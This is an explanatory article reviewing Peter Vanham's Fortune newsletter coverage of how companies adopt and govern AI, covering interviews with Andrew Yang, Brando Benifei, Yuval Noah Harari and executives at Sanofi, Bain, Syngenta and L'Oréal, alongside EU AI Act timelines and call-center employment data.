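# Peter Vanham's Fortune coverage of how companies deploy and govern AI

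## Who Peter Vanham is and what he wrote for Fortune

Peter Vanham is a Belgian business journalist and author who lives in Geneva. In 2022 he joined Fortune, the American business magazine, where he wrote about the global economy, sustainability and the role of companies in society. From April 2023 some of that work covered how executives planned to use artificial intelligence and who should set limits on it. This AI coverage appeared mostly as short interviews and opinion pieces in two newsletters, Impact Report and CEO Daily. Vanham never developed these pieces into a theory of AI governance, and many of their claims come from the people he interviewed.

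Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images or code on request. Responsible AI means companies' own commitments and procedures for limiting the harm their AI systems may do. A company can drop such a commitment when it likes, but it can't opt out of a law like the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems in the European Union according to how risky their use is.

### From the World Economic Forum to Fortune

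Vanham studied commercial engineering at KU Leuven in Belgium and business journalism at Columbia University in New York. He worked as a journalist in Philadelphia, London, Zurich and Berlin, and in 2014 joined the World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation that runs the annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos. *Fortune hires Vanham as executive editor for Fortune Connect*, in Talking Biz News, lists his posts at the Forum as US media lead, lead writer, and finally head of communications for the chairman, Klaus Schwab. In that last job he helped Schwab present his views to the press, according to *Peter Vanham*, a profile by the speaker agency HiCue Speakers. He also ran the Forum's International Media Council, a gathering of editors-in-chief. His first book, *Before I Was CEO* (2016), collected the early career stories of 20 business leaders.

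Before Vanham covered AI, he had spent years close to chief executives, partly as a reporter and partly as a spokesman. That helps explain his access to sources. It is also a reason to check what they told him against other evidence, since he covered some companies whose leaders he had dealt with in his earlier role.

Fortune first hired Vanham to run the editorial side of Fortune Connect, its membership community for executives. He later became editorial director for leadership and, according to the Fortune Global Forum's *Peter Vanham*, co-chair of that conference.

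It is unclear whether Vanham still works at Fortune. His author page, Fortune's *Peter Vanham*, listed him as editorial director in both August and late November 2026, but in August the newest article on it was dated 17 December 2025. Building Bridges' *Peter Vanham*, a biography for a 2026 conference in Geneva, says he "most recently served" in that post, though its heading still gives the Fortune title. ITU's *Peter Vanham*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, lists him as founder and editor in chief of The Cercle, next to a text that places him at Fortune. Most likely, he has moved to a venture of his own and some of these texts are out of date. None of them gives a departure date.

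### Stakeholder capitalism and the 2021 book

Before Fortune, Vanham's best-known work was *Stakeholder Capitalism: A Global Economy that Works for Progress, People and Planet*, published in January 2021. Sources differ on how much of it is his. The title page reads "Klaus Schwab with Peter Vanham", the preface is in Schwab's first person, and Schwab says in the book that the views are his own. The World Economic Forum called Vanham a co-author in its 2021 press release, which also listed him as the press contact. HiCue Speakers credits him with developing the modern version of the model, but a speaker agency has an interest in saying so. Schwab had published the basic idea in 1971. It is safest to treat the book as Schwab's doctrine, which Vanham helped to research and write up.

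*What is stakeholder capitalism?* (Schwab and Vanham, 2021), an article adapted from the book, defines stakeholder capitalism as a form of capitalism in which companies seek to create long-term value and take account of the needs of all their stakeholders and of society at large, instead of only maximising short-term profit for shareholders. A stakeholder is anyone affected by how a company does, such as its workers, customers, suppliers and the town around its factory. Under this definition, a company should serve these groups and the planet as well as its shareholders.

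The opposing view is shareholder primacy, which holds that a company's first duty is to its shareholders. Its best-known defender was the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that the social responsibility of a business is to make profits. He reasoned partly that shareholders can give their own money to whatever causes they like, and that they did not appoint the manager to pick causes for them.

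Schwab and Vanham wrote that the stakeholder model lost influence and might regain it. In the 1950s and 1960s, by their account, Western companies had close ties to the places where they bought, made and sold things, and German workers gained seats on company boards. As companies globalised, those ties loosened and Friedman's view won. Their updated model puts people and the planet at the centre, surrounded by governments, civil society, companies and international bodies. Each keeps its own aim, which for companies is profit in the short run and lasting value in the long run. They argue against shareholder primacy because these aims depend on one another, so a company that pursues profit alone will end up damaging the society it needs.

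That may be right over decades, but it gives a board little help with an individual decision. The definition calls for managers to take everyone's needs into account but doesn't specify whose come first when they conflict. A board can therefore use it to defend quite different decisions.

Suppose an insurer employs 400 people to answer letters about claims, and 250 of them could do the work with generative AI. Retraining the other 150 for new jobs would cost more than the company expects to earn back. A board that believes in shareholder primacy lets them go and pays what the law and their contracts require. A board that takes the stakeholder view counts the harm to those employees in its own right, so it has a reason to retrain them and accept a lower profit. Both boards would retrain them if it paid for itself, so an executive who announces a profitable training programme has not shown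 which view the company holds.

Vanham had discussed much the same problem before generative AI reached most offices. In *An economy that works for workers* (2021), a World Economic Forum podcast episode on unions and retraining, he interviewed Heather Long, an economics correspondent at the Washington Post, about a General Motors plant in Lordstown, Ohio, that closed in 2019. Long found that workers under 45 tended to benefit from publicly funded retraining, but older workers often did not. One man left his community college course after a week because he had been away from classrooms and computers for too long. Thomas Søby, chief economist of the Danish metalworkers' union, described a different arrangement, in which companies can hire and fire easily but people who lose their jobs get income support and training. The union's president had said in the book that people should fear old technology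 rather than new.

Vanham concluded that retraining should start before people lose their jobs, and it mattered little to him whether unions, governments or companies provided it. The Danish example supports the case for unions and governments better than the case for companies. Søby put union membership in Denmark at 70% or more, compared with about 10% in the United States, and the state pays for education. Danish companies can be relaxed about new machines partly because others pay much of the cost of retraining.

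ESG is often mentioned alongside stakeholder capitalism, but it is narrower. It stands for the environmental, social and governance criteria that investors and others use to judge a company's conduct, and ESG reporting is the publication of figures on them, such as carbon emissions. A believer in shareholder primacy can use those figures to help judge which companies will lose money. In August 2023 Fortune ran a piece by Vanham and a colleague on a private equity firm that credited its ESG and diversity policies with better performance, an argument Friedman could have accepted. The Forum tried to connect the two ideas through its "Stakeholder Capitalism Metrics", and more than 60 of its member companies signed up for them in the week the book came out.

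Judging by the index of Wiley-VCH's German edition, the book has a good deal about technology companies. The entries under "Big Tech" include monopolies, a lack of core values, and a call by Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, for European regulators to break up such firms. Automation has its own entry, on robots and the labour market. The World Economic Forum's *Stakeholder Capitalism*, the podcast series that accompanied the book, also had an episode on the growing power of large technology companies. The preface, in which Schwab sets out the plan of the book, doesn't mention AI. It treats technological innovation as one cause of economic change, alongside trade and the use of natural resources. ChatGPT came out almost two years after the book. What Vanham wrote about generative AI in companies can't simply be inferred from the book, although it already covered market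 power and the treatment of workers.

### The two newsletters

*Impact Report* was a weekly letter, usually out on Thursdays, which Fortune described on its archive page as a guide to ESG and stakeholder capitalism. Many editions were written for people who do sustainability work inside companies; one, from July 2023, was a call for chief sustainability officers to clean up their language. Vanham was the main writer but not the only one. Eamon Barrett wrote six editions in a row while Vanham was on paternity leave in February and March 2023, according to that spring's archive. Two other colleagues, Diane Brady and Holly Ojalvo, wrote most of the March 2024 editions. Brady wrote the one of 14 March, on how AI sped up the development of a drug, so it is not part of Vanham's AI coverage. Vanham's last edition is dated 28 March 2024, and the last one in the archive, by Brady, followed a week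 later.

*CEO Daily* has a wider readership of executives. In 2023 it was the newsletter of Alan Murray, then Fortune's chief executive. Vanham first contributed as a stand-in and later wrote for it regularly. From 28 November 2023 he also wrote for a sister publication, *CEO Weekly Europe*.

Editions usually open with a short essay or edited interview of a few hundred words, followed by news items. Vanham labeled his own opinion "My take" in some editions, but in others readers have to rely on quotation marks to distinguish his views from an interviewee's.

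Most of the CEO Daily pieces carry two names, and it isn't clear from the byline alone who wrote what. It is clear from the text of the 5 July 2023 edition, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'* (Vanham and Gordon, 2023). The opening piece, an interview with the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, begins with Vanham greeting readers by name and "filling in for Alan", and ends with his signature and email address. Three news summaries follow, on the pay of Blackstone's chief executive, a Toyota battery and a court ruling against Meta, and then links to other Fortune articles. A closing line credits Nicholas Gordon, an editor in Hong Kong, with curating the edition.

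Vanham therefore wrote the essay, and Gordon selected the news. The same reading works for other editions where Vanham signed the opening piece, whether the other person named is Gordon or another colleague, such as Jackson Fordyce or Claire Zillman. Without that signature, it is safer to credit both. Opinions in an interview still belong to the person who voiced them. Benifei, for example, called everyday harms the real problem in answer to Vanham's question, and Vanham chose the quotations.

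### AI among his other subjects

Vanham's earliest Fortune articles, published in August and September 2022, are all about energy, climate and ESG investing. He began covering AI later, and it never became his main subject. Between 7 February 2023 and 1 August 2024, Fortune published 150 pieces under his byline, some shared with a colleague. Eighteen of the headlines (12%) mention AI or OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The share of pieces that discuss AI is probably somewhat higher, because some may mention it only in the text.

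Vanham's first two AI articles for Fortune appeared within three days of each other in April 2023. The first was about American inaction over AI rules, and the second was an interview with the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. He wrote about AI most often at the start of 2024, when Fortune published five of his articles on it between 18 January and 13 February, beginning with a report from Davos on how AI and war had pushed climate and health aside. The table sorts the eighteen articles by subject and adds one from 2025.

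| Subject | Pieces |
|---|---|
| Rules and risks | US and EU regulation (25 April 2023); Andrew Yang (27 April 2023); French president Emmanuel Macron on investing in AI (15 June 2023); Brando Benifei on the EU law (5 July 2023); the historian Yuval Noah Harari on AI and democracy (11 July 2023) |
| Work and training | The Hollywood writers' agreement (2 October 2023); training in European companies (30 January 2024); Europe's ageing workforce (6 February 2024); Google's training fund (13 February 2024) |
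| Uses in business | Green energy in small American towns (22 August 2023); health care (25 January 2024); startups in Italy and Belgium (3 April 2024); the drugmaker Sanofi and OpenAI (29 May 2024); the consultancy Bain on generative AI (3 July 2024); the agriculture company Syngenta (1 August 2024); the cosmetics company L'Oréal (12 June 2025) |
| The companies that build AI | The leadership crisis at OpenAI (22 November 2023) |
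| Business and politics | AI at Davos (18 January 2024); the French election and business (8 July 2024) |

This count excludes a 4 January 2024 essay on effective altruism, a movement and academic field that seeks the most effective ways to help others, because its headline does not mention AI.

He wrote far more about climate. In December 2023 alone, Fortune published four of his pieces on the UN climate conference in Dubai, and his other subjects that month included trade wars and a bank that pays no bonuses. He also covered stakeholder capitalism, which was losing support at the time. In June 2023 Fortune ran a headline declaring "ESG" dead as a label, and in May 2024 he and Gordon reported in Fortune that the movement was about to lose two of its champions, Schwab and the banker Jamie Dimon.

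After Impact Report ended, Vanham wrote more profiles of chief executives. In the summer of 2024, Fortune published his profile of the head of the Four Seasons hotels, who likes an empty inbox. A few weeks later, it published his profile of Syngenta's chief, under a headline that mentions both AI and classic books. In 2025 he wrote mainly about tariffs and European industry, and only one of 15 headlines, for an article on L'Oréal, was about AI. His 17 December article that year was about duty-free shops in China.

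## Whether companies should wait, and who should set the rules

Vanham began writing about AI when many of the people building it were publicly warning about it. Fordyce and Murray (2023) wrote in CEO Daily on 24 April 2023, in *4 CEOs’ apocalyptic warnings about the power of A.I*, that the warnings called for action. Vanham stood in for Murray the next day. The people he quoted that spring and summer disagreed about whether companies should hold back and which dangers the law should address first.

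### Andrew Yang's case for caution

Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who ran for US president in 2020, signed an open letter in March 2023 asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google whom Vanham's article calls a former Facebook executive. The letter did not ask other companies to stop using existing models. Vanham (2023) nevertheless extended the request to them in *‘You can’t trust A.I.’*, telling readers that Yang wanted their companies to wait and asking Yang what a pause would mean for businesses other than OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

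Yang's published answers are less definite than that introduction. He never tells an ordinary company to hold off for six months. He says even a rich company can't easily know what is "inside the wiring" of an AI system, and sometimes the developers can't explain how it arrived at a result. A company can pay for monitoring to at least track what the system does, or decide not to use AI at all. If it does use AI, Yang wants it to tell customers where and ask them to report anything that looks wrong.

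Monitoring and disclosure don't make the system easier to explain. If an insurer uses a model to draft its replies to claims, monitoring might reveal that the model turns down more claims from one part of town, and telling customers that a model wrote the letter gives them a reason to ask for a person to review it. The insurer still wouldn't know why the model turned down more of those claims. It could correct the letters or switch the model off, but by then some customers would have received a wrong refusal.

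Vanham also asked whether business or government should take the lead on safeguards. Yang answered that governments should, "in an ideal world". He said that companies are not in the business of employing lots of people, and that they are almost bound to use AI if it helps them pursue their goals and shareholder value. Yang was describing how companies behave under shareholder primacy, and did not say they should behave that way.

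He was also sure that a consultancy whose staff used AI would have an advantage over one whose staff did not. If so, a company that waits alone loses business to its rivals and protects few jobs. Waiting makes sense mainly when competitors have to wait too, which requires government action or an agreement among all of them. Yang's case for a pause therefore depends on his case for public safeguards.

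No such pause followed. That June, Musk said he had not expected anyone to agree to it, according to *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023).

### Vanham's reply

Below the interview, Vanham wrote that Yang's views made him "more eager to try it out—cautiously". He trusted Yang on competition because Yang had spent six years running a technology-based company in the test-preparation market. Both men thought that companies with AI would outcompete those without it. Yang concluded that workers would need protection and Vanham that companies should get started, and the two views are compatible.

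He didn't answer Yang's other point, about systems that nobody can fully explain. He also didn't say what caution would involve, such as which uses a company should avoid or which results should make it stop.

For practical help, Vanham recommended explainers on the EU AI Act from the World Economic Forum, his former employer, and the consultancy PwC. He also pointed readers to the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that offered workshops and an online resource center. He joked that anyone who wanted NIST's help with AI would have to write to a plain email address.

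NIST published the framework in January 2023. It divides managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A company decides who is responsible for AI risk, works out where it uses AI and whom that could affect, tests for the harms it has identified, and acts on the results. The insurer would put its letter-writing model on a list, compare refusals across groups of customers, and choose an error rate at which people take over again.

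This makes "cautiously" somewhat more specific, but the framework is voluntary. The insurer picks the error rate, and NIST does not check whether the insurer stays within it. Under the competitive pressure that Yang described, a company could follow every step and still set itself very loose limits.

### What has happened to call center jobs

Yang made one claim that can be checked against later figures. He said that if companies could get ChatGPT to turn a prompt into products or services, "2 million Americans working in call centers can be replaced". He gave no date, and strictly he was describing what the technology would make possible. But he did expect the next model, GPT-5, to make a "non-trivial amount of employment" obsolete.

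The best recent global figures come from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. It reports that headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight straight quarters, after no year-on-year falls in the firm's earlier data, which go back to 2009. The decline began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call center employment tracked other office employment until ChatGPT came out, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing. That comparison makes a general slump in office jobs an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't prove that chatbots caused the fall.

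A 5.3% drop is far from replacement. If American call centers had shrunk by the same share, about 106,000 of Yang's 2 million jobs would have disappeared. The actual American loss may well be higher, since rich countries were the first to cut. CMP Research counted about 2.6 million frontline customer-contact workers in the United States in 2025, fewer than the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had projected for 2034. Simple AI, which sells AI to contact centers, reported that count in a blog post, *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*. The count may cover a wider group of workers than Yang had in mind.

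Managers' plans also suggest a gradual decline. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 321 customer service leaders in autumn 2025 and found that 31% had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to by early 2027. 85% were giving their human agents wider responsibilities as AI reduced the number of calls and messages.

Outsourcing is still growing in the Philippines, a centre of the trade. The industry there employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), although that total includes IT services and other office work. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily once AI reduces language barriers. An American call centre worker could then lose a job to a person in Manila who uses AI. Yang's remark leaves out this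 kind of displacement, and it would not show up in global headcounts.

So far the evidence supports Yang on the direction of change but not its scale. It gives more support to his worry about what happens to people afterwards. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8% of the call center workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data, which pay more. Half moved into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

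Yang went further in February 2026, predicting that millions of white-collar workers would lose their jobs to AI within 12 to 18 months, including call center workers, lawyers, coders and accountants. Fore (2026), in *Ex–presidential candidate Andrew Yang warns that millions of white-collar workers will lose*, set the prediction beside Yang's 2023 answers to Vanham. Unlike those answers, the new prediction has a deadline, which falls between February and August 2027.

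### The EU's lead

Two days before the Yang interview, Vanham and Fordyce (2023), in *U.S. inaction on A.I. regulation leaves the EU to take the lead*, saw "remarkably little regulation underway" in the United States and named the NIST framework as the most notable effort. The EU AI Act, by contrast, would have the force of law. Vanham expected the European Parliament to approve it that spring and the law to be operational by the end of 2023. Companies might then need approval to sell "high-risk" applications, and might face outright bans on some. He thought other countries would follow the EU. The draft had reportedly inspired similar rules in China, while Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, had only just started on a proposal.

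American technology companies were lobbying hard over the draft. One of the most contested points was whether general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT should count as high-risk. Vanham ended with Sampsa Samila, a professor at IESE Business School, who considered both bias and market concentration real concerns. Samila added that the companies lobbying for regulation were the ones that stood to gain from greater market power. A large company can want both rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow and an exemption for its own main product without contradicting itself. Its general support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of which rules it will accept.

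Vanham returned to the subject on 15 June, in an edition from a technology fair in Paris where the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to "invest like crazy" in AI. In *France President Emmanuel Macron isn’t worried about A.I. destroying humanity*, Vanham and Gordon (2023) contrasted this with American AI leaders who were asking Washington for regulation. Mistral AI, a four-week-old French company with no product, had just raised $113 million.

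The contrast was too sharp, because Macron had also urged the EU to pass AI rules as soon as possible, according to an AFP report carried by Energy Daily. He opposed a Europe that regulated first and invested far less than America and China. Vanham's own comment in that edition was more careful. He cited Amara's Law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The call center figures so far fit the first half of that saying.

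The AI Act took much longer than Vanham expected. The EU adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force that August, but its duties start in stages. In July 2026 the EU postponed some of the most important ones through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes this law as the first formal set of changes to the Act. The dates below follow *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

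| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain AI practices; duty to improve staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on sale by then) |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale in August 2026; ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images | 2 December 2026 |
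| High-risk uses, such as hiring, education, policing and the courts | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Vanham was right that the EU would have a binding law while the main American framework he described was voluntary. He was about four years too early on the high-risk rules, the part he emphasised. "Approval" was also too strong a word, since most providers of high-risk systems in fields such as hiring will assess their own compliance. General-purpose models were given separate rules instead of being classed as high-risk.

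Supervision is behind schedule as well. Every member state had to name its authorities by August 2025, but several had yet to do so when FPF reviewed progress in the summer of 2026. The omnibus also softened companies' duty on staff knowledge, from ensuring a sufficient level as far as they could to only supporting its development.

Yang advised companies to disclose every use of AI that might affect a customer, and EU law now requires part of this. Since August 2026, a company that offers a chatbot in the EU has had to build it so that users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. The insurer's letters could fall outside this rule, because the customer never talks to the model.

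### Everyday harms and extreme risks

Fortune (2023) reported in June on a Yale survey of 119 chief executives, 34% of whom thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years. Another 8% thought it could do so within five. The remaining 58% said it could never happen and that they weren't worried.

Vanham asked Brando Benifei, who was steering the AI Act through the European Parliament, about this fear. Benifei said people should not underestimate the danger that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had warned of, but should not "over-debate" it either, because the argument could distract from what consumers already faced. He wanted the law to deal with risks in employment, infrastructure, the courts and elections. In the interview, which Vanham and Gordon published, he listed mass surveillance through biometric cameras, real-time predictive policing, deepfakes that defame citizens or politicians,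 and discrimination by hiring software. The law would either ban such uses or put them under scrutiny. Benifei also stressed that he wanted AI to thrive, and thought legal certainty would help developers and users.

His argument assumes that attention is scarce, so time spent on extinction leaves less for hiring software. That may often be true for a legislature, but the AI Act came to cover both. Its rules for general-purpose models include extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk". Under the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models, signatories that make the most powerful ones are expected to assess the risk that humans lose control of them.

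Those rules have applied since August 2025, while the hiring rules that Benifei cared about will not apply until December 2027. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) reported that the uses given extra time include analysing CVs and assessing loan applications. FPF attributes the delay to late technical standards and missing guidance, during a wider push by the Commission to reduce the burden on business. Talk of extinction does not seem to have caused the delay.

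Benifei's priorities did shape the one new ban. In May 2026 the Commission reviewed the lists of banned and high-risk uses and found a possible gap around sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The omnibus closed the gap, addressing two harms that people already suffer.

The delay is a problem for another part of his argument. "Reality is about what happens today," he told Vanham, but companies will not have to follow the hiring rules until almost four and a half years after he said it. A law that takes that long to apply has to anticipate future systems, regardless of which harms it prioritizes.

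Harari's warning does not belong fully to either side, because the bots he worried about were close at hand but the loss he feared was enormous. *‘Sapiens’ author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* (Vanham and Gordon, 11 July 2023) reports what he told a UN summit in Geneva the week before. Harari called AI the first tool in history that can make decisions and come up with ideas by itself. He argued that if people can't tell humans from bots, trust will collapse, and democracy with it.

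According to Vanham, Harari wanted minimum spending on safety and prison terms of up to 20 years for developers who create bots and let them "run wild". The prison proposal was narrower than Vanham's summary suggests, applying only to people who pass bots off as humans and to platform operators who fail to take effective measures against it. *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'* (Mollman, 2023) had reported three days earlier that Harari compared fake people to counterfeit money but did not want to outlaw bots as such. He had no objection to an AI doctor if patients knew it was not human. The AI Act's transparency duties have a similar purpose, but they carry fines instead of prison.

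In the same edition, Vanham mentions a visit to Klaus Schwab, his former boss, who said AI took up so much of his agenda that he had hardly any time for other things. Vanham does not report what Schwab thought companies or governments should do about AI.

Vanham then gave his own view, drawing on Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. He wrote that the novel's plain lesson is that inventors should make sure their inventions are safe, but he found a deeper lesson in the history that followed. In his view, the worst suffering of the 19th and early 20th centuries came from unequal access to the riches of technology and deliberate decisions to go to war, not from a monster. His position is closer to Benifei's than to Altman's, though Benifei spoke mainly of rights and safety, and Vanham of who gets the gains.

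The history supports Vanham only if AI resembles the machines of that period. A steam engine could not choose whom to harm, so only people could make the decisions that led to suffering. Harari claimed that AI differs on this point. Vanham reported that claim a few paragraphs earlier but does not address it in his argument from history.

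## What executives told him about putting AI to work

Most of the executives Vanham interviewed about AI in 2024 and 2025 had already decided to use it, and Yang's advice to wait did not come up. They gave him figures on speed, spending and customers but said much less about who checks the results.

### How Sanofi shared its data with OpenAI

Vanham's most detailed case is Sanofi, the French drugmaker. On 21 May 2024, Sanofi (2024) announced that it would build software for drug development with OpenAI and Formation Bio, a company that develops drugs and builds technology for running clinical trials. Eight days later, Vanham and Gordon (2024) published a phone interview with Sanofi's chief executive, Paul Hudson, in *Sanofi’s CEO is giving OpenAI access to its data*.

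Sanofi supplies the project with its own data. OpenAI supplies its models and lets the partners fine-tune them by training them further on narrower material, so that they do better at a particular job. Formation Bio supplies engineers and the platform on which the teams build and run the tools. The partners wanted software that would speed up every stage of a drug's development. Hudson hoped it would help Sanofi design molecules and find the patients who would benefit from a drug.

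He also wanted to know in advance which drugs would fail, so that Sanofi could spend its money on better candidates. Developing a drug costs Sanofi $3 billion to $4 billion, he told Vanham, and 80% fail in phase 1, the first round of tests in people.

Suppose a company has ten drug candidates and eight would fail in phase 1. If a model identifies four of those eight, the company runs six trials instead of ten and its success rate rises from 20% to 33%. But the model might also reject one of the two drugs that work. That mistake is hard to discover because nobody tests a drug after the company drops it. Hudson did not discuss this risk in the published interview.

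Vanham also didn't discuss controls on the data. Sanofi's announcement doesn't specify which databases OpenAI could use, whether they held patient records, or whether OpenAI could train models for other customers on them. It mentions that OpenAI's independent board approved the partnership, but that approval doesn't protect Sanofi's patients. The contract may well cover all of this, but Vanham's readers had no way to tell. His own reservation was commercial; he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the partnership would save billions or bring in new revenue.

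Vanham also did not challenge Hudson's contrast between Sanofi and other companies. Hudson said that a company can buy a licence for OpenAI's tools, feel good about it and write a press release, whereas Sanofi was putting language models to work. Sanofi had also put out a press release, and it had no results to show at that point. Three weeks later Fortune ran Vanham's profile of Hudson, with a headline about the advice Hudson gets from his three children.

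### What came of the Sanofi project

Hudson expected the first results by the end of 2024, most likely first drafts of documents for the FDA, the American drug regulator. The partners did release a product that year, but it was a tool for recruiting patients for clinical trials, described in Formation Bio's *Introducing Muse* (2024), published on 12 November.

Muse first gathers research on a disease, the people who have it and competing treatments. It then suggests which patients a trial should look for and how to reach them. Finally, it writes recruitment materials and screening questionnaires for different groups and languages. According to Formation Bio, this cuts the planning and writing from months to minutes, though the trial still has to find and enrol willing patients.

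The announcement gives more detail about safeguards than Hudson gave Vanham. None of Muse's data sources contain information that identifies a person. One component applies guidelines from regulators and the ethics boards that review clinical trials, and human experts work alongside it. Formation Bio doesn't explain how much of the material those experts check, or what happens when they disagree with the tool.

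Sanofi planned to use Muse first in phase 3 trials, the large late-stage ones, for multiple sclerosis. It was developing two drugs for the disease, but the partners had not announced which of them, if either, would be involved (Lobo, 2024, *AI tool aims to accelerate clinical trial patient recruitment*). The day before the launch, Hudson urged businesses at a Fortune conference to stop "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI (Mikhail, 2024, *CEO of pharma giant Sanofi says businesses should stop ‘AI washing’*).

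By July 2026 Sanofi had many more AI tools. *How Sanofi Deploys AI at Scale to Transform Medicine Journey* (Potter, 2026) describes about ten, for jobs from designing trials to running factories. One of them, FUSION, comes close to what Hudson wanted in 2024. It simulates trials using models of a disease and clinical data, and Sanofi uses its forecasts to help decide whether to continue with a drug. The article's only accuracy figure, over 95%, is for a tool that reviews scientific literature, and it gives none for FUSION's forecasts.

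Potter also describes Sanofi's responsible AI framework, RAISE, which has five principles: responsibility, safety, fairness, transparency and eco-consciousness. The article doesn't explain who enforces them. It also doesn't mention Muse or OpenAI. The partnership may still be active, but Sanofi has turned to other suppliers as well. In June 2026 it licensed K Pro from the AI company Owkin for five years and agreed to develop AI agents with Owkin, according to MyPharma Editions' *Owkin va développer des agents IA dans le cadre d’une collaboration pluriannuelle* (2026).

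Hudson had left by then. Bloomberg's *Sanofi Replaces CEO Hudson, Names First Woman at Helm* (2026) reports that Sanofi replaced him in February 2026 after a large increase in research spending failed to bring rapid results. The spending went well beyond AI, and two years is a short time in an industry where a drug can take more than ten years to develop. The partnership has produced working software, but nobody outside the companies can tell yet whether it has made any drug cheaper or more likely to succeed.

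### Bain, Syngenta and L'Oréal

Christophe De Vusser had just become head of the consultancy Bain when he told Vanham that generative AI had "not yet reached its tipping point". *New Bain global managing partner predicts what it will take* (Vanham and Gordon, 2024) gives his estimate that AI had changed 20% to 25% of Bain's own work and would soon change up to half. For example, junior consultants no longer made charts by hand. Without saying when, he predicted that the real impact would come once AI could handle video and audio as well as text and change whole work processes, or even replace people with robots.

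De Vusser added that advice on AI "and the supporting technologies" drove 30% of Bain's business. "That sounds like a tipping point to me," Vanham wrote. He disclosed that De Vusser was a former colleague from the Brussels office, and he warned readers that consultants work with companies to make their predictions come true. Bain had been a partner of OpenAI since February 2023 and had helped the retailer Carrefour use OpenAI's technology.

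Vanham came closest here to contradicting an executive in these interviews, but the 30% doesn't settle the point. It measures how much clients pay for advice, and a company may hire consultants because it hasn't worked out how to use AI. De Vusser meant a change in how companies organise their work, and his firm later shifted its emphasis on that subject. In its outlook for 2026, Bain called the technology "the easy part" and attributed about two-thirds of the success of its clients' projects to data, processes and managing change.

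Syngenta, which makes seeds and crop chemicals, is owned by the Chinese state company Sinochem. Its chief executive, Jeff Rowe, told Vanham that all of its research projects to find new active ingredients use machine learning to choose and improve molecules (Vanham, 2024, *Syngenta CEO Jeff Rowe is incorporating AI and taking inspiration*). Rowe called the result a major improvement for farmers but gave no figures for ingredients found, time saved or failures avoided.

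Rowe also wanted "more innovation and less regulation". He was talking about farmers' access to new tools in a changing climate, so the remark is not evidence of his views on AI law. But it is relevant to the molecules his models help to select, since regulators have to judge whether those are safe. Vanham mentioned the controversy over Syngenta's products in his introduction but did not raise it in the published questions, which also covered Rowe's morning routine and favourite books. The questions may have been gentle because the interview had taken months of emails and calls, plus a meeting in Davos, to arrange, though the series was never meant as an interrogation.

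A year later, L'Oréal's chief executive, Nicolas Hieronimus, described how the company uses AI in cosmetics research. Vanham (2025) reports in *L’Oréal’s CEO is betting on radical innovation in the age of AI* that the company spends more than €1.3 billion a year on research and has 16 terabytes of its own beauty data. Its laboratories use AI to scan hundreds of new molecules a year, when a single one used to take months. Hieronimus cited Melasyl, an ingredient in a dark-spot serum, as an example of a new molecule.

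For customers, L'Oréal had launched Beauty Genius, an AI agent that recommends products, and more than 100,000 people had used it. Hieronimus argued that good recommendations keep customers loyal, and L'Oréal finds that loyal customers buy up to eight times as much as others. This doesn't show that the agent made anyone loyal, because people who already like L'Oréal are probably more willing to ask its agent for advice, and they would have bought more anyway. To test the claim, the company would have to offer the agent to a random half of its customers and compare what the two halves spend.

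Vanham also did not ask about L'Oréal's conflict of interest. A shopper wants the product that suits her skin, but L'Oréal earns money only if she buys one of its own. The interview appeared on the day Fortune named L'Oréal the most innovative company in Europe, in a ranking compiled with the data firm Statista, and it reads partly as a presentation of the winner. The company fell to sixth place the next year, according to Fortune (2026). L'Oréal's *Beauty Tech acceleration with AI* has since reported a much larger figure, more than 120 million uses of the company's beauty technology. That figure covers many services across 31 brands, so it can't show how Beauty Genius has grown.

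### Health care and the call for rules

Roy Jakobs, who runs the health technology company Philips, told Vanham in Davos in January 2024 that AI was ready for use in medical imaging, where hospitals have long backlogs. Philips had algorithms that reschedule appointments, speed up scans, improve their quality and help with diagnosis. In *AI is ready to start changing health care*, Vanham (2024) reported that Jakobs saw three things missing: training for clinicians, a financial reward for using the technology, and regulation. Jakobs complained that governments had moved on from health to war.

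The headline gave Philips's side of the story, that people are to blame for holding AI back. A hospital that has no budget to retrain its radiologists, or no rule on who is liable for a missed tumour, has good reasons to hold off. Vanham himself concluded that technology can do good, harm or nothing, depending on the priorities and policies of those in charge, but his piece included no hospital manager, doctor or patient explaining their priorities.

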